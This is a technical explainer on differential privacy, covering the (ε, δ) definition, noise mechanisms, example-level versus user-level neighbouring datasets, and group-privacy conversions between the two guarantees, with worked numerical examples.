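# Example-Level and User-Level Differential Privacy

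## What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy is a mathematical definition of privacy for computations on personal data, such as calculating a single statistic, producing a table of counts or training a machine-learning model. A computation meets the definition if every output is nearly as likely with any one unit of the data as without it. The unit is usually one record or one person. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced the idea in 2006. Large technology companies and the US Census Bureau now use it, though NIST, the US standards agency, still sees a lack of standards as an obstacle to using it well.

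*The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014), a widely used textbook, describes several ways that older privacy protections fail. Removing names from hospital data did not protect the governor of Massachusetts, whose medical records someone identified by matching the "anonymised" file against the public voter roll. Publishing only totals does not help much either. If an analyst asks a medical database how many patients carry the sickle cell trait, then how many patients not named X carry it, the difference between the totals reveals X's status. A data holder could refuse the second question, but the refusal can itself reveal information, and if analysts may ask complicated enough questions, there may be no procedure for detecting such pairs.

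These attacks rely on outside information, and nobody can list in advance what an outsider will know. Differential privacy therefore makes no assumption about the outsider and constrains only the procedure that produces the output.

### The definition

A mechanism is a randomised procedure that takes a dataset and returns an output. The randomness is essential because a deterministic procedure whose output depends on the data can reveal an individual record. Some two datasets must give different outputs, and changing one into the other a record at a time must at some point produce a pair that differ in a single record and give different outputs. An observer who knows that the dataset is one of that pair can work out the differing record from the output.

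Now take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in exactly one unit. Such datasets are neighbours. A mechanism M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbours and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] is the probability that the mechanism M, run on D, returns an output in S. The data are fixed, so the probability comes entirely from the mechanism's own randomness. ε (epsilon), which is zero or more, limits the factor by which the two probabilities may differ to about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1, and nearly 3,000 at ε = 8. δ (delta) allows a small additional difference. Either dataset can be D, so the limit applies whether including Alice's record makes an output more likely or less likely.

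When δ is above zero, the condition has to hold for every set S of outputs, not just for each single output. A mechanism that publishes the entire dataset with a very long random number attached would pass a check of outputs one at a time, because each output has a probability below δ.

Randomised response, an old survey technique, illustrates the definition. Each respondent flips a coin. On tails they answer truthfully, and on heads they flip again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone whose true answer is yes says "yes" with probability 3/4, and someone whose true answer is no says it with probability 1/4. The ratio is 3, so the survey satisfies the definition with ε = ln 3, about 1.1, and δ = 0.

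The formula comes from two 2006 papers. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, by Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, introduced the version with δ = 0 under the name ε-indistinguishability. *Our Data, Ourselves*, by Dwork, Kenthapadi and colleagues, added δ.

### Reading ε

When δ = 0, differential privacy limits how much an observer can learn from the output about whether Alice's record is in the dataset, even if the observer knows every other record. By Bayes' rule, the observer's odds that her record is included, after seeing the output, equal the prior odds times the ratio of the two probabilities in the formula. The definition keeps that ratio between e^−ε and e^ε, so an observer who starts at 50% can end no higher than e^ε/(1 + e^ε). The table gives this ceiling and the ceilings for observers who start with lower probabilities.

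| ε | from 1% | from 10% | from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 11% | 52% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 23% | 73% |
| 2 | 6.9% | 45% | 88% |
| 5 | 60% | 94% | 99.3% |
| 8 | 97% | 99.7% | 99.97% |

*Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail*, a post on the blog Ted is writing things, plots the same curves and uses the rise from 10% to 94% at ε = 5 to show how fast they get scary. At ε = 8, the formula rules out almost nothing.

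Statisticians may find the same limit more natural as a bound on a hypothesis test. If a test for Alice's presence flags her in 5% of runs when she is absent, it can flag her in at most 5% × e^ε of runs when she is present. That is 14% at ε = 1 and 37% at ε = 2. At ε = 8, the test could flag her in up to 99.97% of runs.

Differential privacy also limits how much joining a dataset can raise Alice's risk of harm. At ε = 1, a bad event that would happen to her with probability 1% if she stayed out happens with probability at most 2.7% if she joins. Dwork and Roth derive this bound for any event that follows from the output, whatever Alice's preferences over such events.

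These are all worst-case upper bounds. A mechanism with a stated ε of 8 may leak far less than the table permits, because the revealing output may be very unlikely, the worst pair of datasets may never occur in practice, or the observer may lack the knowledge needed to exploit either. The formula doesn't establish any of these conditions, so anyone relying on them needs separate evidence.

### Sensitivity and a noisy count

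The amount of randomness a mechanism needs depends on how much one unit can change the answer. The sensitivity of a computed quantity is the most it can change between any two neighbouring datasets, so it depends on the quantity being computed and not on the data actually collected.

Suppose a hospital holds one record per patient and wants to publish how many patients have a certain diagnosis. The true count is 412. Adding or removing one patient changes the count by at most 1, so the sensitivity is 1. The hospital adds a random number to 412 before publishing it. This number is drawn from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetric with a sharp peak at 0 and has density (1/(2b)) · exp(−|y|/b). The scale b is the sensitivity divided by ε, which here is 1/ε.

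This works because the neighbouring dataset, with one diagnosed patient removed, has a count of 411, only one less than 412. The density of a published value z is proportional to exp(−ε|z − 412|) for the original dataset and exp(−ε|z − 411|) for the neighbouring one. The exponents therefore differ by at most ε, and the densities by at most a factor of e^ε. With ε = 1, any published value of 412 or above is e times as likely under 412 as under 411. An observer who initially considered the two counts equally likely would then assign 412 a probability of 73%, the ceiling in the table.

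The loss of accuracy is modest. Laplace noise exceeds t/ε in absolute value with probability e^−t, so the published count lies within 3 of the truth about 95% of the time at ε = 1, and within 30 at ε = 0.1. The error does not depend on the size of the database, so an error of 30 is a problem for a hospital with 412 cases but negligible for a national registry with 400,000.

The amount of noise needed depends on how much one person can change the answers. Dwork and Roth take a list of 10,000 possible first names and ask which were the most common in the 2010 US census, which requires counting the people with each name. Each person has one first name and affects one count, so the sensitivity of the whole table is still 1. With ε = 1, there is a 95% chance that none of the 10,000 published counts is off by more than about 12, in a country of over 300 million. If the list instead held 10,000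 unrelated yes-or-no questions, one person could change every answer, and this method would need noise 10,000 times larger. A sum of incomes has infinite sensitivity because incomes have no upper limit, so the analyst has to cap each contribution before adding noise. DP-SGD, the usual way to train a model with differential privacy, also combines a cap with noise.

### What δ allows

Laplace noise needs no δ, but Gaussian noise does, because the ratio between the Gaussian densities for two neighbouring datasets keeps growing in the tail and eventually exceeds any fixed e^ε. Outputs that far out are rare, and δ accounts for them. For a count, *Our Data, Ourselves* shows that Gaussian noise with variance 2 ln(2/δ)/ε² is enough when ε is at most 1. In many settings a guarantee with δ = 0 is impossible or ruins the accuracy, so most people accept a small δ.

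δ must be much smaller than 1/n, where n is the number of records. Suppose a mechanism picks one of the n records uniformly at random and publishes it in full. Replacing Alice's record with someone else's changes the output only when the mechanism picks that record, which happens with probability 1/n. The probability of any set of outputs therefore changes by at most 1/n, so the mechanism satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n. With a million records, δ is only one in a million, yet every run publishes someone's full record.

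Dwork, McSherry and colleagues used the random-record mechanism to explain why they chose a multiplicative limit. A purely additive limit, without the factor e^ε, has to let each record change the output probabilities by roughly 1/n. If it allowed much less, replacing all n records one after another would hardly change the output, so the output would carry almost no information about the data. But a limit of 1/n permits the random-record mechanism. The multiplicative limit rules it out, because an output that has probability zero without Alice's record must also have probability zero with it.

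δ lets some of this trouble back in, so its size relative to 1/n matters more than its size in the abstract. Dwork and Roth call values around 1/n "very dangerous". Canonne (2021), in *What is δ, and what δifference does it make?*, considers a mechanism that releases a random fraction δ of the records, which exposes δn people, and concludes that δn must be far below 1. A theorem by Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2014), in *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy*, points the same way. They ask how often an observer could draw substantially different conclusions depending on whether the mechanism used a given person's data, and bound that probability by 4√(nδ). For a million records, δ = 10⁻⁸ leaves a bound of 40%, which is not much of a guarantee, while δ = 10⁻¹² brings it down to 0.4%.

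Even with a suitable δ, the definition allows an algorithm that can reveal everyone's data. A post on the blog Ted is writing things describes one that returns the number 42 with probability 1 − δ and the whole database otherwise, which satisfies the definition with ε = 0. The algorithms people use do not behave like this. With Gaussian noise, most outputs that exceed the e^ε limit exceed it only slightly, and larger excesses are rarer.

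The common description of δ as "the probability that privacy fails" is slightly inaccurate. An output's privacy loss is the logarithm of the ratio between its probabilities under two neighbouring datasets. If the loss exceeds ε with probability at most δ, the mechanism satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy. The converse is false, as Canonne notes, although Dwork and Roth treat it as true. When an output's loss is just above ε, only part of its probability counts towards δ, about a tenth at a loss of ε + 0.1. A mechanism's loss can therefore exceed ε by small amounts with probability greater than δ.

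### Several releases, and what happens afterwards

When a data holder runs several mechanisms on the same data, their ε and δ values each add up. This composition rule holds even if an analyst chooses each question after seeing the previous answers. It also applies when two hospitals publish separately about overlapping sets of patients.

Post-processing does not weaken a differential privacy guarantee. Anything someone computes from a private output without going back to the data satisfies the same ε and δ, whatever method they use and whatever else they know. For a model trained with differential privacy, this includes all the text it generates.

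### What it does not promise

Dwork (2011) gives the example of Mary, a smoker whose insurance premiums rise after a study finds that smoking causes cancer. The finding harms her, but it is not a breach under differential privacy because it would have harmed her just as much if she had not taken part. Her insurer learned a fact about people in general and applied it to her, and the purpose of studies is to let analysts learn such facts.

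In the table above, an observer at ε = 1 who starts at 50% cannot get past 73%. This limit holds if the observer already knows all the other records, or if those records carry no information about the one being guessed. Mary's insurer meets neither condition. It did not know the other records, and it learned from them how smoking and cancer are related, which also applies to Mary. It might therefore well go from 50% to near certainty about her risk without contradicting the table.

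A general test of privacy therefore has to compare what an observer would conclude from a release that used Mary's data with what the same observer would conclude from one that did not, rather than compare the insurer's opinion before and after the release. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022), which applies the idea to the 2020 US census, calls this a posterior-to-posterior comparison. Kasiviswanathan and Smith show that, when δ is 0, it is essentially equivalent to the formula, whatever the observer knew beforehand. Differential privacy also does not create secrecy where there was none. If a survey shows that a private trait goes along with a publicly visible one, observers can guess the private trait more accurately for everyone with the visible one, whether or not they took part.

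### The open word in the formula

The guarantee depends on which datasets count as neighbours, which the formula does not specify. The 2017 journal version of the founding paper by Dwork, McSherry and colleagues describes differential privacy as a family of definitions, one for each choice of possible datasets and of a distance between them. The hospital example made this choice implicitly by using one row per patient. Suppose the hospital instead keeps one row per visit and counts the visits that ended in the diagnosis. A patient who came five times can change the count by 5. Noise scaled to a sensitivity of 1 still gives a correct guarantee with ε = 1, but only for a single visit.

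## Two ways to define neighbouring datasets

A hospital that keeps one row per visit can still protect whole patients if each row also identifies the patient. A dataset D is then a collection of pairs (u, x), where u identifies a user and x is the content of one record. D_u denotes all records in D with identifier u.

Suppose the hospital also runs an online advice service, which has received five messages. Ana wrote three of them, a₁, a₂ and a₃, all about her asthma. Ben wrote one, b, about a rash, and Carla wrote one, c, about asthma.

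D = {(Ana, a₁), (Ana, a₂), (Ana, a₃), (Ben, b), (Carla, c)}

### One record or one user

Two datasets are example-level neighbours if one equals the other minus a single record. In symbols, D′ = D ∖ {(u, x)} for one pair (u, x) in D, or the same with D and D′ swapped. They are user-level neighbours if one equals the other minus everything that belongs to one user, so D′ = D ∖ D_u for one user u, or again the reverse. The five messages have these neighbours by removal:

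| Unit | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Example | a₁ | a₂, a₃, b, c |
| Example | a₂ | a₁, a₃, b, c |
| Example | a₃ | a₁, a₂, b, c |
| Example | b | a₁, a₂, a₃, c |
| Example | c | a₁, a₂, a₃, b |
| User | Ana | b, c |
| User | Ben | a₁, a₂, a₃, c |
| User | Carla | a₁, a₂, a₃, b |

D also has an unlimited number of neighbours by addition, because a sixth message could have any content and a fourth user could contribute any set of messages.

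Ben and Carla each wrote one message, so removing either person is the same as removing their message, and both definitions count the result as a neighbour of D. Only the user-level definition also counts {b, c}, which is D without any of Ana's messages. A mechanism with an example-level guarantee must make D hard to tell from a copy that lacks one of Ana's messages, but its ε doesn't directly limit how easily an observer can tell D from a copy that lacks all of them. Ana probably cares most about whether anyone can learn that she wrote to the service at all.

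For user-level privacy, *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) treats everything one user contributed as a single unit. Under this definition, the hospital has three units, one of them large, and the same (ε, δ) condition applies to them as to single records.

If every dataset the mechanism might receive has exactly one record per user, the two definitions give the same pairs of neighbouring datasets, and a guarantee under one also holds under the other, with the same ε and δ. But if Ana, Ben and Carla each happen to write once on a service that lets people write as often as they like, the definitions still differ, because a user-level guarantee must also protect somebody who writes fifty times.

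### All of a user's data, or any part of it

D and {a₂, a₃, b, c} are example-level neighbours but not user-level neighbours, because Ana is in both. Getting from one to the other by adding or removing whole users takes two steps, removing Ana and then adding her back with only two messages.

Some researchers therefore let a single user-level step change part of a user's data. *Hybrid-PDP* (Ding, Chen and Dong, 2026) allows one step to insert or delete some or all of a user's records. Under this definition, D has nine neighbours by removal instead of three. Seven come from removing one, two or all three of Ana's messages, and the other two come from removing Ben's message or Carla's. The nine include all five example-level neighbours. Razeghi uses the narrower definition, in which a user's records are all added or removed together.

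The choice of reading can change how much noise a mechanism needs. Suppose the hospital publishes how many people wrote once, twice and three times. For D, these counts are 2, 0 and 1. Removing Ana entirely changes them to 2, 0 and 0, a total change of 1. Removing one of her messages changes them to 2, 1 and 0, a total change of 2, because she moves from one count to another. Laplace noise with scale 1/ε is therefore enough if neighbouring datasets differ by a whole user, but a scale of 2/ε is needed if they may differ in part of a user's data. A scale of 1/ε is also too small for example-level privacy, since deleting a single message caused the larger change. Ding and colleagues state that a user-level guarantee always covers single records at the same ε, which is true for their definition but not for the one that only adds or removes whole users.

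The formula in a published definition sometimes has to be read together with the wording around it. *Plume* (Amin, Gillenwater et al., 2022) describes a system that Google uses for private statistics on very large datasets. It calls two datasets neighbours if they differ only in the presence of a single user. Its formula counts the users present in one dataset but not the other, and allows at most one. Taken alone, the formula would make D a neighbour of a dataset in which Ana, Ben and Carla had all written different messages, because the same three people are present in both. The wording rules this out.

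### Adding, replacing and blanking out

So far every comparison has been between a dataset and a copy with something missing. This rule for deciding which datasets are neighbours is called add/remove adjacency. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025) treats the adjacency rule and the unit of privacy as separate choices, so either unit can go with any of the three common rules.

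Under replace adjacency, two datasets are neighbours if replacing one unit in the first with a different unit gives the second. For single records, the condition is |D ∖ D′| = |D′ ∖ D| = 1, meaning that each dataset has exactly one record that the other lacks. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (Pillutla, Choquette-Choo et al., 2025) uses this definition by default. Other authors call it edit, exchange or substitution adjacency. Some call it bounded, because the dataset's size stays fixed, and call add/remove adjacency unbounded.

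Zero-out adjacency replaces a unit with a blank, usually written ⊥, that contributes zero to whatever the mechanism computes. *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (2024) describes the blank as a "ghost" record. This helps when a program processes data in fixed batches. For example, a program that reads the five messages in order, two at a time, gets the batches (a₁, a₂), (a₃, b) and (c). Removing a₁ changes every batch, leaving (a₂, a₃) and (b, c), while replacing a₁ with a blank changes only the first. According to *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), ε means essentially the same thing under zero-out as under add/remove.

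According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025), one replacement amounts to one removal and one addition, so a given ε is roughly twice as strong a guarantee under replacement as under the other two rules. The general conversion, which *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* uses, turns an (ε, δ) guarantee under zero-out into (2ε, δ(1 + e^ε)) under replacement. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, that gives ε = 2 and a δ just under four times as large. At ε = 8 and the same δ, it gives ε = 16 and multiplies δ by about 3,000, to 0.003, which is far too large for a dataset of a million people. Analysing a particular mechanism directly often gives a tighter bound than the general conversion.

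The "twice as strong" rule has an exception. *Differentially Private Multi-Sampling from Distributions* (2024) favours replacement because add/remove assumes that the size of the dataset is not public. A mechanism that publishes the exact number of messages, 5, satisfies example-level replacement with ε = 0, since every neighbour also has five. It fails under add/remove at any ε, since some neighbours have four. A replacement guarantee therefore does not imply an add/remove guarantee unless the size is already public or the mechanism protects it separately. At the user level, replacement fixes the number of users but not the number of messages. If Dan, who wrote one message, replaces Ana, the total falls from five to three, so the hospital can't publish the exact total without privacy loss.

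Authors differ in their defaults. *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (2024) uses add/remove, as do Ponomareva and colleagues, while Pillutla and colleagues use replacement. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2022) notes that work in the field often glosses over the choice, and that it often makes no difference. The privacy losses of several releases add up the same way under any rule, provided the analyst uses the same one throughout. The choice matters when a mechanism runs on a random sample of the data and its privacy analysis counts the sampling as extra protection, as in most private training.

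### What one user can do to a count

The number of messages about asthma has an example-level sensitivity of 1, like the hospital's count of diagnoses. But removing all of Ana's messages from D lowers the number from 4 to 1.

That change of 3 is not the user-level sensitivity, because another user might write 300 times. If the hospital doesn't limit the number of messages per user, the sensitivity is infinite, as it was for the sum of incomes. If it allows at most k messages per user, called a contribution bound, the sensitivity is k. This holds whether neighbouring datasets must differ by all of one user's messages or may differ by only some of them, because a removed user can have k matching messages.

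The hospital has to enforce the bound itself, for instance by keeping k of each user's messages at random and discarding the rest. Plume, by Amin and colleagues, similarly limits how many categories each user can contribute to. Discarding data biases the result but reduces the noise that privacy requires. Razeghi keeps all the records, adds up each user's contributions and scales the total down if it exceeds a fixed bound. At ε = 1, the 95% margin of error on the hospital's published count grows from 3 under the example-level definition to 9 under the user-level definition with k = 3.

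Replacement does not change the sensitivity of this count. Replacing an asthma message with one about a rash lowers the count by 1, and no replacement can change it by more. The doubling occurs when one replacement can change two parts of a result. Suppose the hospital publishes the number of messages on each topic, which for D is 4 about asthma and 1 about a rash. Removing a₁ gives 3 and 1, a total change of 1. Replacing a₁ with a message about a rash gives 3 and 2, a total change of 2. Similarly, the census table of 10,000 first names has sensitivity 1 under add/remove and 2 under replacement. Gaussian noise depends on the straight-line distance between results instead of the total change, so for these tables replacement increases the sensitivity by a factor of √2.

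Sums behave the same way if the values can be negative. When each value lies between −C and C, removing one changes the sum by at most C, while replacing C with −C changes it by 2C. When the values lie between 0 and C, replacing one changes the sum by at most C. In private training, the contributions are vectors of limited length that can point in opposite directions, so replacement doubles the sensitivity.

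The table gives the sensitivity of both results when each user can write at most k messages on any topics.

| Adjacency | Unit | One neighbour of D | Asthma count | Counts by topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add/remove | Example | a₁ is missing | 1 | 1 |
| Add/remove | User | Everything Ana wrote is missing | k | k |
| Replace | Example | A message about a rash takes the place of a₁ | 1 | 2 |
| Replace | User | Dan, with three messages about a rash, takes Ana's place | k | 2k |
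| Zero-out | Example | ⊥ takes the place of a₁ | 1 | 1 |
| Zero-out | User | ⊥ takes the place of everything Ana wrote | k | k |

Asking a different question sometimes avoids k. If we count the people who wrote about asthma instead of the messages, the answer is 2, and one message or one user can change it by at most 1, however often anyone writes.

### Where the two terms come from

The early definitions had little need to distinguish examples from users, because they assumed one record per person. In 2006, Dwork, in *Differential Privacy*, stated the condition for datasets "differing on at most one element" and explained it in terms of a participant who removes her data. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues had used replacement in their founding paper, comparing lists of a fixed, known length. Their later journal version uses add/remove instead, with the larger dataset containing one additional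 individual's data. In 2010, Dwork's *Differential Privacy in New Settings* still described the databases in the literature as collections of rows, with each person's data in a single row. Amin and colleagues point out that two systems for private database queries, Microsoft's PINQ and Uber's FLEX, also assume that each user contributes only one record.

The contrast between event-level and user-level privacy comes from work on continual observation, in which data keep arriving and a mechanism keeps publishing updated results. In *Differential Privacy Under Continual Observation*, Dwork, Naor and colleagues (2010) compared two websites. People would visit a self-assessment site for H1N1 flu perhaps once, so event-level privacy, which hides the presence or absence of a single visit, is enough. People use a search engine repeatedly, so Dwork and colleagues asked what a mechanism could still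 compute under user-level privacy. The mechanism's outputs would have to be essentially the same with or without a person's entire history, however many searches it contained and however they were spread among other people's.

Under their formal definition, two streams of symbols are adjacent if changing some occurrences of one symbol x in the first stream to another symbol x′ produces the second. Event-level adjacency is the special case with at most one changed occurrence. Because only some occurrences need to change, this is one of the definitions that let any part of a user's data differ. It is also a form of replacement, chosen to keep the streams the same length so that each position can stand for a moment in time. An earlier definition, which Dwork describes, let any number of occurrences of x be present or absent, so two adjacent streams could have very different lengths.

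One of the main results in the paper by Dwork, Naor and colleagues is a counter that publishes a running total of events, such as visits to the flu site, with event-level privacy. Dwork explains that an accurate counter can't generally provide user-level privacy, because a person who causes many of the events must noticeably raise the published total. A mechanism avoids this problem if it can limit each person to one or a few counted events, and Dwork uses this idea to build estimates with user-level privacy on top of an event-level counter.

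For some questions no such trick exists. One example is the fraction of users whose number of appearances leaves a given remainder when divided by a fixed number. Dwork, Naor and colleagues showed that no reasonably accurate algorithm can release this fraction continually with user-level privacy, although an accurate algorithm exists for a single release. Even where user-level privacy is possible, Dong, Luo and Yi found in *Continual Observation under User-level Differential Privacy* that the 2010 user-level mechanisms have weak accuracy guarantees, whereas the event-level versions come close to the best accuracy possible for a single release on a broad class of problems.

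### Other names for the same units

Most alternatives to "example-level" cause no confusion. Ding and colleagues write "record-level", Ponomareva and colleagues also use "instance-level", and "event-level" remains common for data streams. Authors sometimes write "action-level" when each record is one thing a person did, such as sharing a link.

"Item-level" privacy has two incompatible meanings. In *A Generative Framework for Personalized Learning and Estimation* (Ozkara, Girgis and colleagues, 2022), which concerns models that many users train together without pooling their data, it protects a single data point and is the alternative to user-level privacy. *Private Counting of Distinct and k-Occurring Items in Time Windows* (Ghazi, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) studies streams in which the same item can appear many times. There, item-level privacy is stricter than event-level privacy because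 it also protects an item's repeated appearances. If the items are user identifiers, it amounts to user-level privacy. What the term means in a given paper therefore depends on how that paper defines neighbouring datasets.

Network data have a similar pair of terms. If nodes are people and edges are their relationships, edge privacy protects one relationship, while node privacy protects a person and all of that person's relationships.

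## Converting between example-level and user-level guarantees

A data holder who has proved one guarantee often needs the other. A hospital with a user-level guarantee may want to know how well it protects a single message. Another hospital, whose software supports only example-level privacy, may want to know how well it protects a patient who wrote ten messages. Converting a user-level guarantee to an example-level one at most doubles ε. In the other direction, the guarantee weakens as the number of records a user can have grows.

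### From users to examples

Suppose a mechanism M has a user-level guarantee with parameters (ε, δ). If the definition lets neighbouring datasets differ in any part of one user's records, as Ding and colleagues' definition does, then deleting one of a user's messages produces a neighbouring dataset. M therefore has an example-level guarantee with the same ε and δ.

The same is true under replacement when every user has exactly m records, because changing one record replaces that user's m records with another set of m. *Optimal User-Level Private Stochastic Convex Optimization and Mean Estimation with Heavy Tails* (2026) uses this to extend impossibility results from the example-level setting to the user-level setting. Any user-level algorithm can run on a dataset of N single records if we split the dataset into blocks of m and treat each block as a user. Changing one record changes only one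 block, so this gives an example-level algorithm with the same privacy parameters. Therefore, if no example-level algorithm can estimate a quantity accurately from N independent records, no user-level algorithm can do it from N/m users with m independent records each.

The conversion costs something when only adding or removing a whole user produces a neighbour, which is how *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020) defines user-level neighbours. Let D be the hospital's five messages, D′ the same dataset without a₁, and E the dataset without any of Ana's messages. D and D′ are two user-level steps apart, with E in between, so the guarantee applies twice. For every set S of outputs,

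Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(E) ∈ S] + δ

Pr[M(E) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Substituting the second line into the first gives

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^(2ε) · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + (1 + e^ε)δ

The argument also works with D and D′ swapped and for any user with at least two records, so M has an example-level guarantee of (2ε, (1 + e^ε)δ). For a user with only one record, the original (ε, δ) guarantee applies, because deleting that record removes the user. The proof has the same structure as the one for converting a zero-out guarantee to a replacement guarantee.

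Some mechanisms need the factor of 2. Suppose each record is a positive or negative number. M adds up each user's records, clips each total to the range from −1 to 1, sums the clipped totals over all users and adds Laplace noise of scale 1/ε. Adding or removing a whole user changes the sum by at most 1. M therefore satisfies user-level (ε, 0)-differential privacy by the standard result for Laplace noise, which *Bounding User Contributions for User-Level Differentially Private Mean Estimation* (2025) states for user-level sensitivity.

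A user with the records −1 and 2 has a total of 1, which clipping leaves unchanged. Deleting the 2 makes the total −1, which clipping also leaves unchanged, so the sum falls by 2. If the other users contribute c, the two exact answers are c + 1 and c − 1, and any published value of c + 1 or more is e^(2ε) times as likely with the 2 as without it. At ε = 1, the published value is at least c + 1 in 50% of runs with the record and 6.8% of runs without it. The ratio is 7.4, but an example-level ε of 1 would allow at most 2.7. Keeping ε = 1 for single records would require a δ of about 0.39, which is too large for the guarantee to be useful.

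The doubling in this example comes from records with opposite signs. If no record can be negative, every clipped total lies between 0 and 1, so deleting one record changes the sum by at most 1, and the mechanism protects single records at the same ε as whole users. A data holder who knows how a mechanism works can calculate its example-level sensitivity directly, and needs the general rule only when that is impossible.

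### From examples to users

Suppose instead that M has an example-level guarantee and that no user has more than k records. Deleting all of a user's records one at a time takes at most k example-level steps. Group privacy bounds how much M's output distribution can change over several such steps.

Let D₀, D₁, …, D_k be a chain of datasets in which each differs from the next by one record. Group privacy states that, for every set S of outputs,

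Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S] ≤ e^(kε) · Pr[M(D_k) ∈ S] + δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1)

The proof is by induction on k. When k = 1 the fraction equals 1, and the statement is just the definition of example-level privacy. Assume it holds for chains of k − 1 steps. The first step of the longer chain gives

Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] + δ

The chain from D₁ to D_k has k − 1 steps, so the assumption gives

Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^((k−1)ε) · Pr[M(D_k) ∈ S] + δ · (e^((k−1)ε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1)

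Put this into the previous line. The factor in front of Pr[M(D_k) ∈ S] becomes e^ε · e^((k−1)ε) = e^(kε), and the remaining terms are

δ · [1 + e^ε(e^((k−1)ε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1)] = δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1)

By induction, a user with at most k records has a guarantee of (kε, δ(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1)). The factor multiplying δ is the sum 1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε), so δ grows exponentially with k, while ε grows in proportion to k.

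*Between Pure and Approximate Differential Privacy* (Steinke and Ullman, 2015) gives the formula in this form. In their work on counting items in streams, Ghazi and colleagues note that it holds for any definition of neighbours, provided each step in the chain is between neighbours under that definition. With k = 2 and steps of one whole user, it gives the (2ε, (1 + e^ε)δ) guarantee from the earlier proof.

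People often copy the formula wrongly. Some copies of *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) print the numerator as e^(kε−1) instead of e^(kε) − 1, which understates δ by a factor of about e when kε is large. The error is easy to see at k = 1, where the correct expression equals δ for every ε, but the misprinted one is too large when ε is small and too small when ε is large. In *Errata to the Complexity of Differential Privacy*, Vadhan (2017) corrects several places where he had omitted the factor k from the looser bound k · e^(kε) · δ.

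### Worked numbers

Suppose a mechanism has an example-level guarantee of (0.5, 10⁻⁸) and no user has more than 10 records. Then kε = 5, and the factor multiplying δ is (e^5 − 1)/(e^0.5 − 1) = 147.4/0.649, or about 227. The user-level guarantee is therefore about (5, 2.3 × 10⁻⁶). The misprinted formula would give a δ of 8.4 × 10⁻⁷.

To convert in the other direction, a data holder starts from a user-level target of (ε, δ) and sets the example-level parameters to ε/k and δ(e^(ε/k) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). With a target of (8, 10⁻⁶) and k = 10, the mechanism needs an example-level ε of 0.8 and an example-level δ of 10⁻⁶ × 1.226/2,980, about 4.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Dividing δ by 10 as well as ε is not enough, because an example-level guarantee of (0.8, 10⁻⁷) gives a user-level δ of 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, over 200 times the target.

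### Why k must be a real limit

Without a bound on k, an example-level guarantee gives no user-level guarantee that covers everybody. For example, the hospital's count of asthma messages, with Laplace noise of scale 2, has an example-level guarantee of ε = 0.5. Someone who wrote 40 asthma messages raises the exact count by 40. An observer who knows everyone else's messages can check whether the published count exceeds the count of those messages by more than 20. That happens in 99.998% of runs if the person's messages are in the data and 0.002% if they are not. Any user-level guarantee the hospital announces, with any ε and any δ below 1, would fail for a person with enough messages.

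The data holder can't set k to the largest number of records any user has in the dataset, because another dataset may include a heavier user, and publishing that number can reveal something about the heaviest user. They therefore need to fix k in advance as a contribution bound. A common way to enforce the bound is to keep only each user's first k records, as *Click Without Compromise* (2024) describes for online advertising data.

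Capping weakens the guarantee for single records. Suppose the hospital keeps the first two messages from each person, so it keeps Ana's a₁ and a₂ and drops a₃. If she had never sent a₁, the hospital would have kept a₂ and a₃. Removing one message from the original data thus changes the capped data by two records, one lost and one gained. Ding and colleagues find the same limit of two records for the capping step in their system. A mechanism with an example-level guarantee of (ε, δ) on the capped data therefore has a guarantee of only (2ε, (1 + e^ε)δ) on the original messages.

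The user-level guarantee also depends on how neighbouring datasets are defined. If they differ by the removal of a whole person, at most k records disappear from the capped data, so the group privacy formula applies with k steps. If they may differ in any part of a person's data, the formula in general needs 2k steps, unless the data holder can show directly that the output changes less. For example, suppose k is 2 and the cap keeps the first two of a person's four messages. If those two are deleted, the capped data contains the other two instead, a change of four steps (two removals and two additions).

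### Users with more records get less protection

Under an example-level guarantee, the group privacy formula gives each user a bound that depends on how many records they have. The table applies the formula to a guarantee of (0.5, 10⁻⁸). The last column shows how confident an observer who starts at 50% could become, after seeing the output, that the user is in the dataset, ignoring δ.

| Records | ε for the user | δ for the user | Ceiling from 50% |
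|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 62% |
| 2 | 1 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 73% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 92% |
| 10 | 5 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.3% |
| 20 | 10 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 99.995% |
| 36 | 18 | above 1 | none |

At 36 records, the group-level δ exceeds 1 and the bound guarantees nothing, because any mechanism satisfies the definition with δ = 1. Steinke and Ullman put the largest group with meaningful protection at roughly log(1/δ)/ε records, where δ is the example-level value. Here that is about 37.

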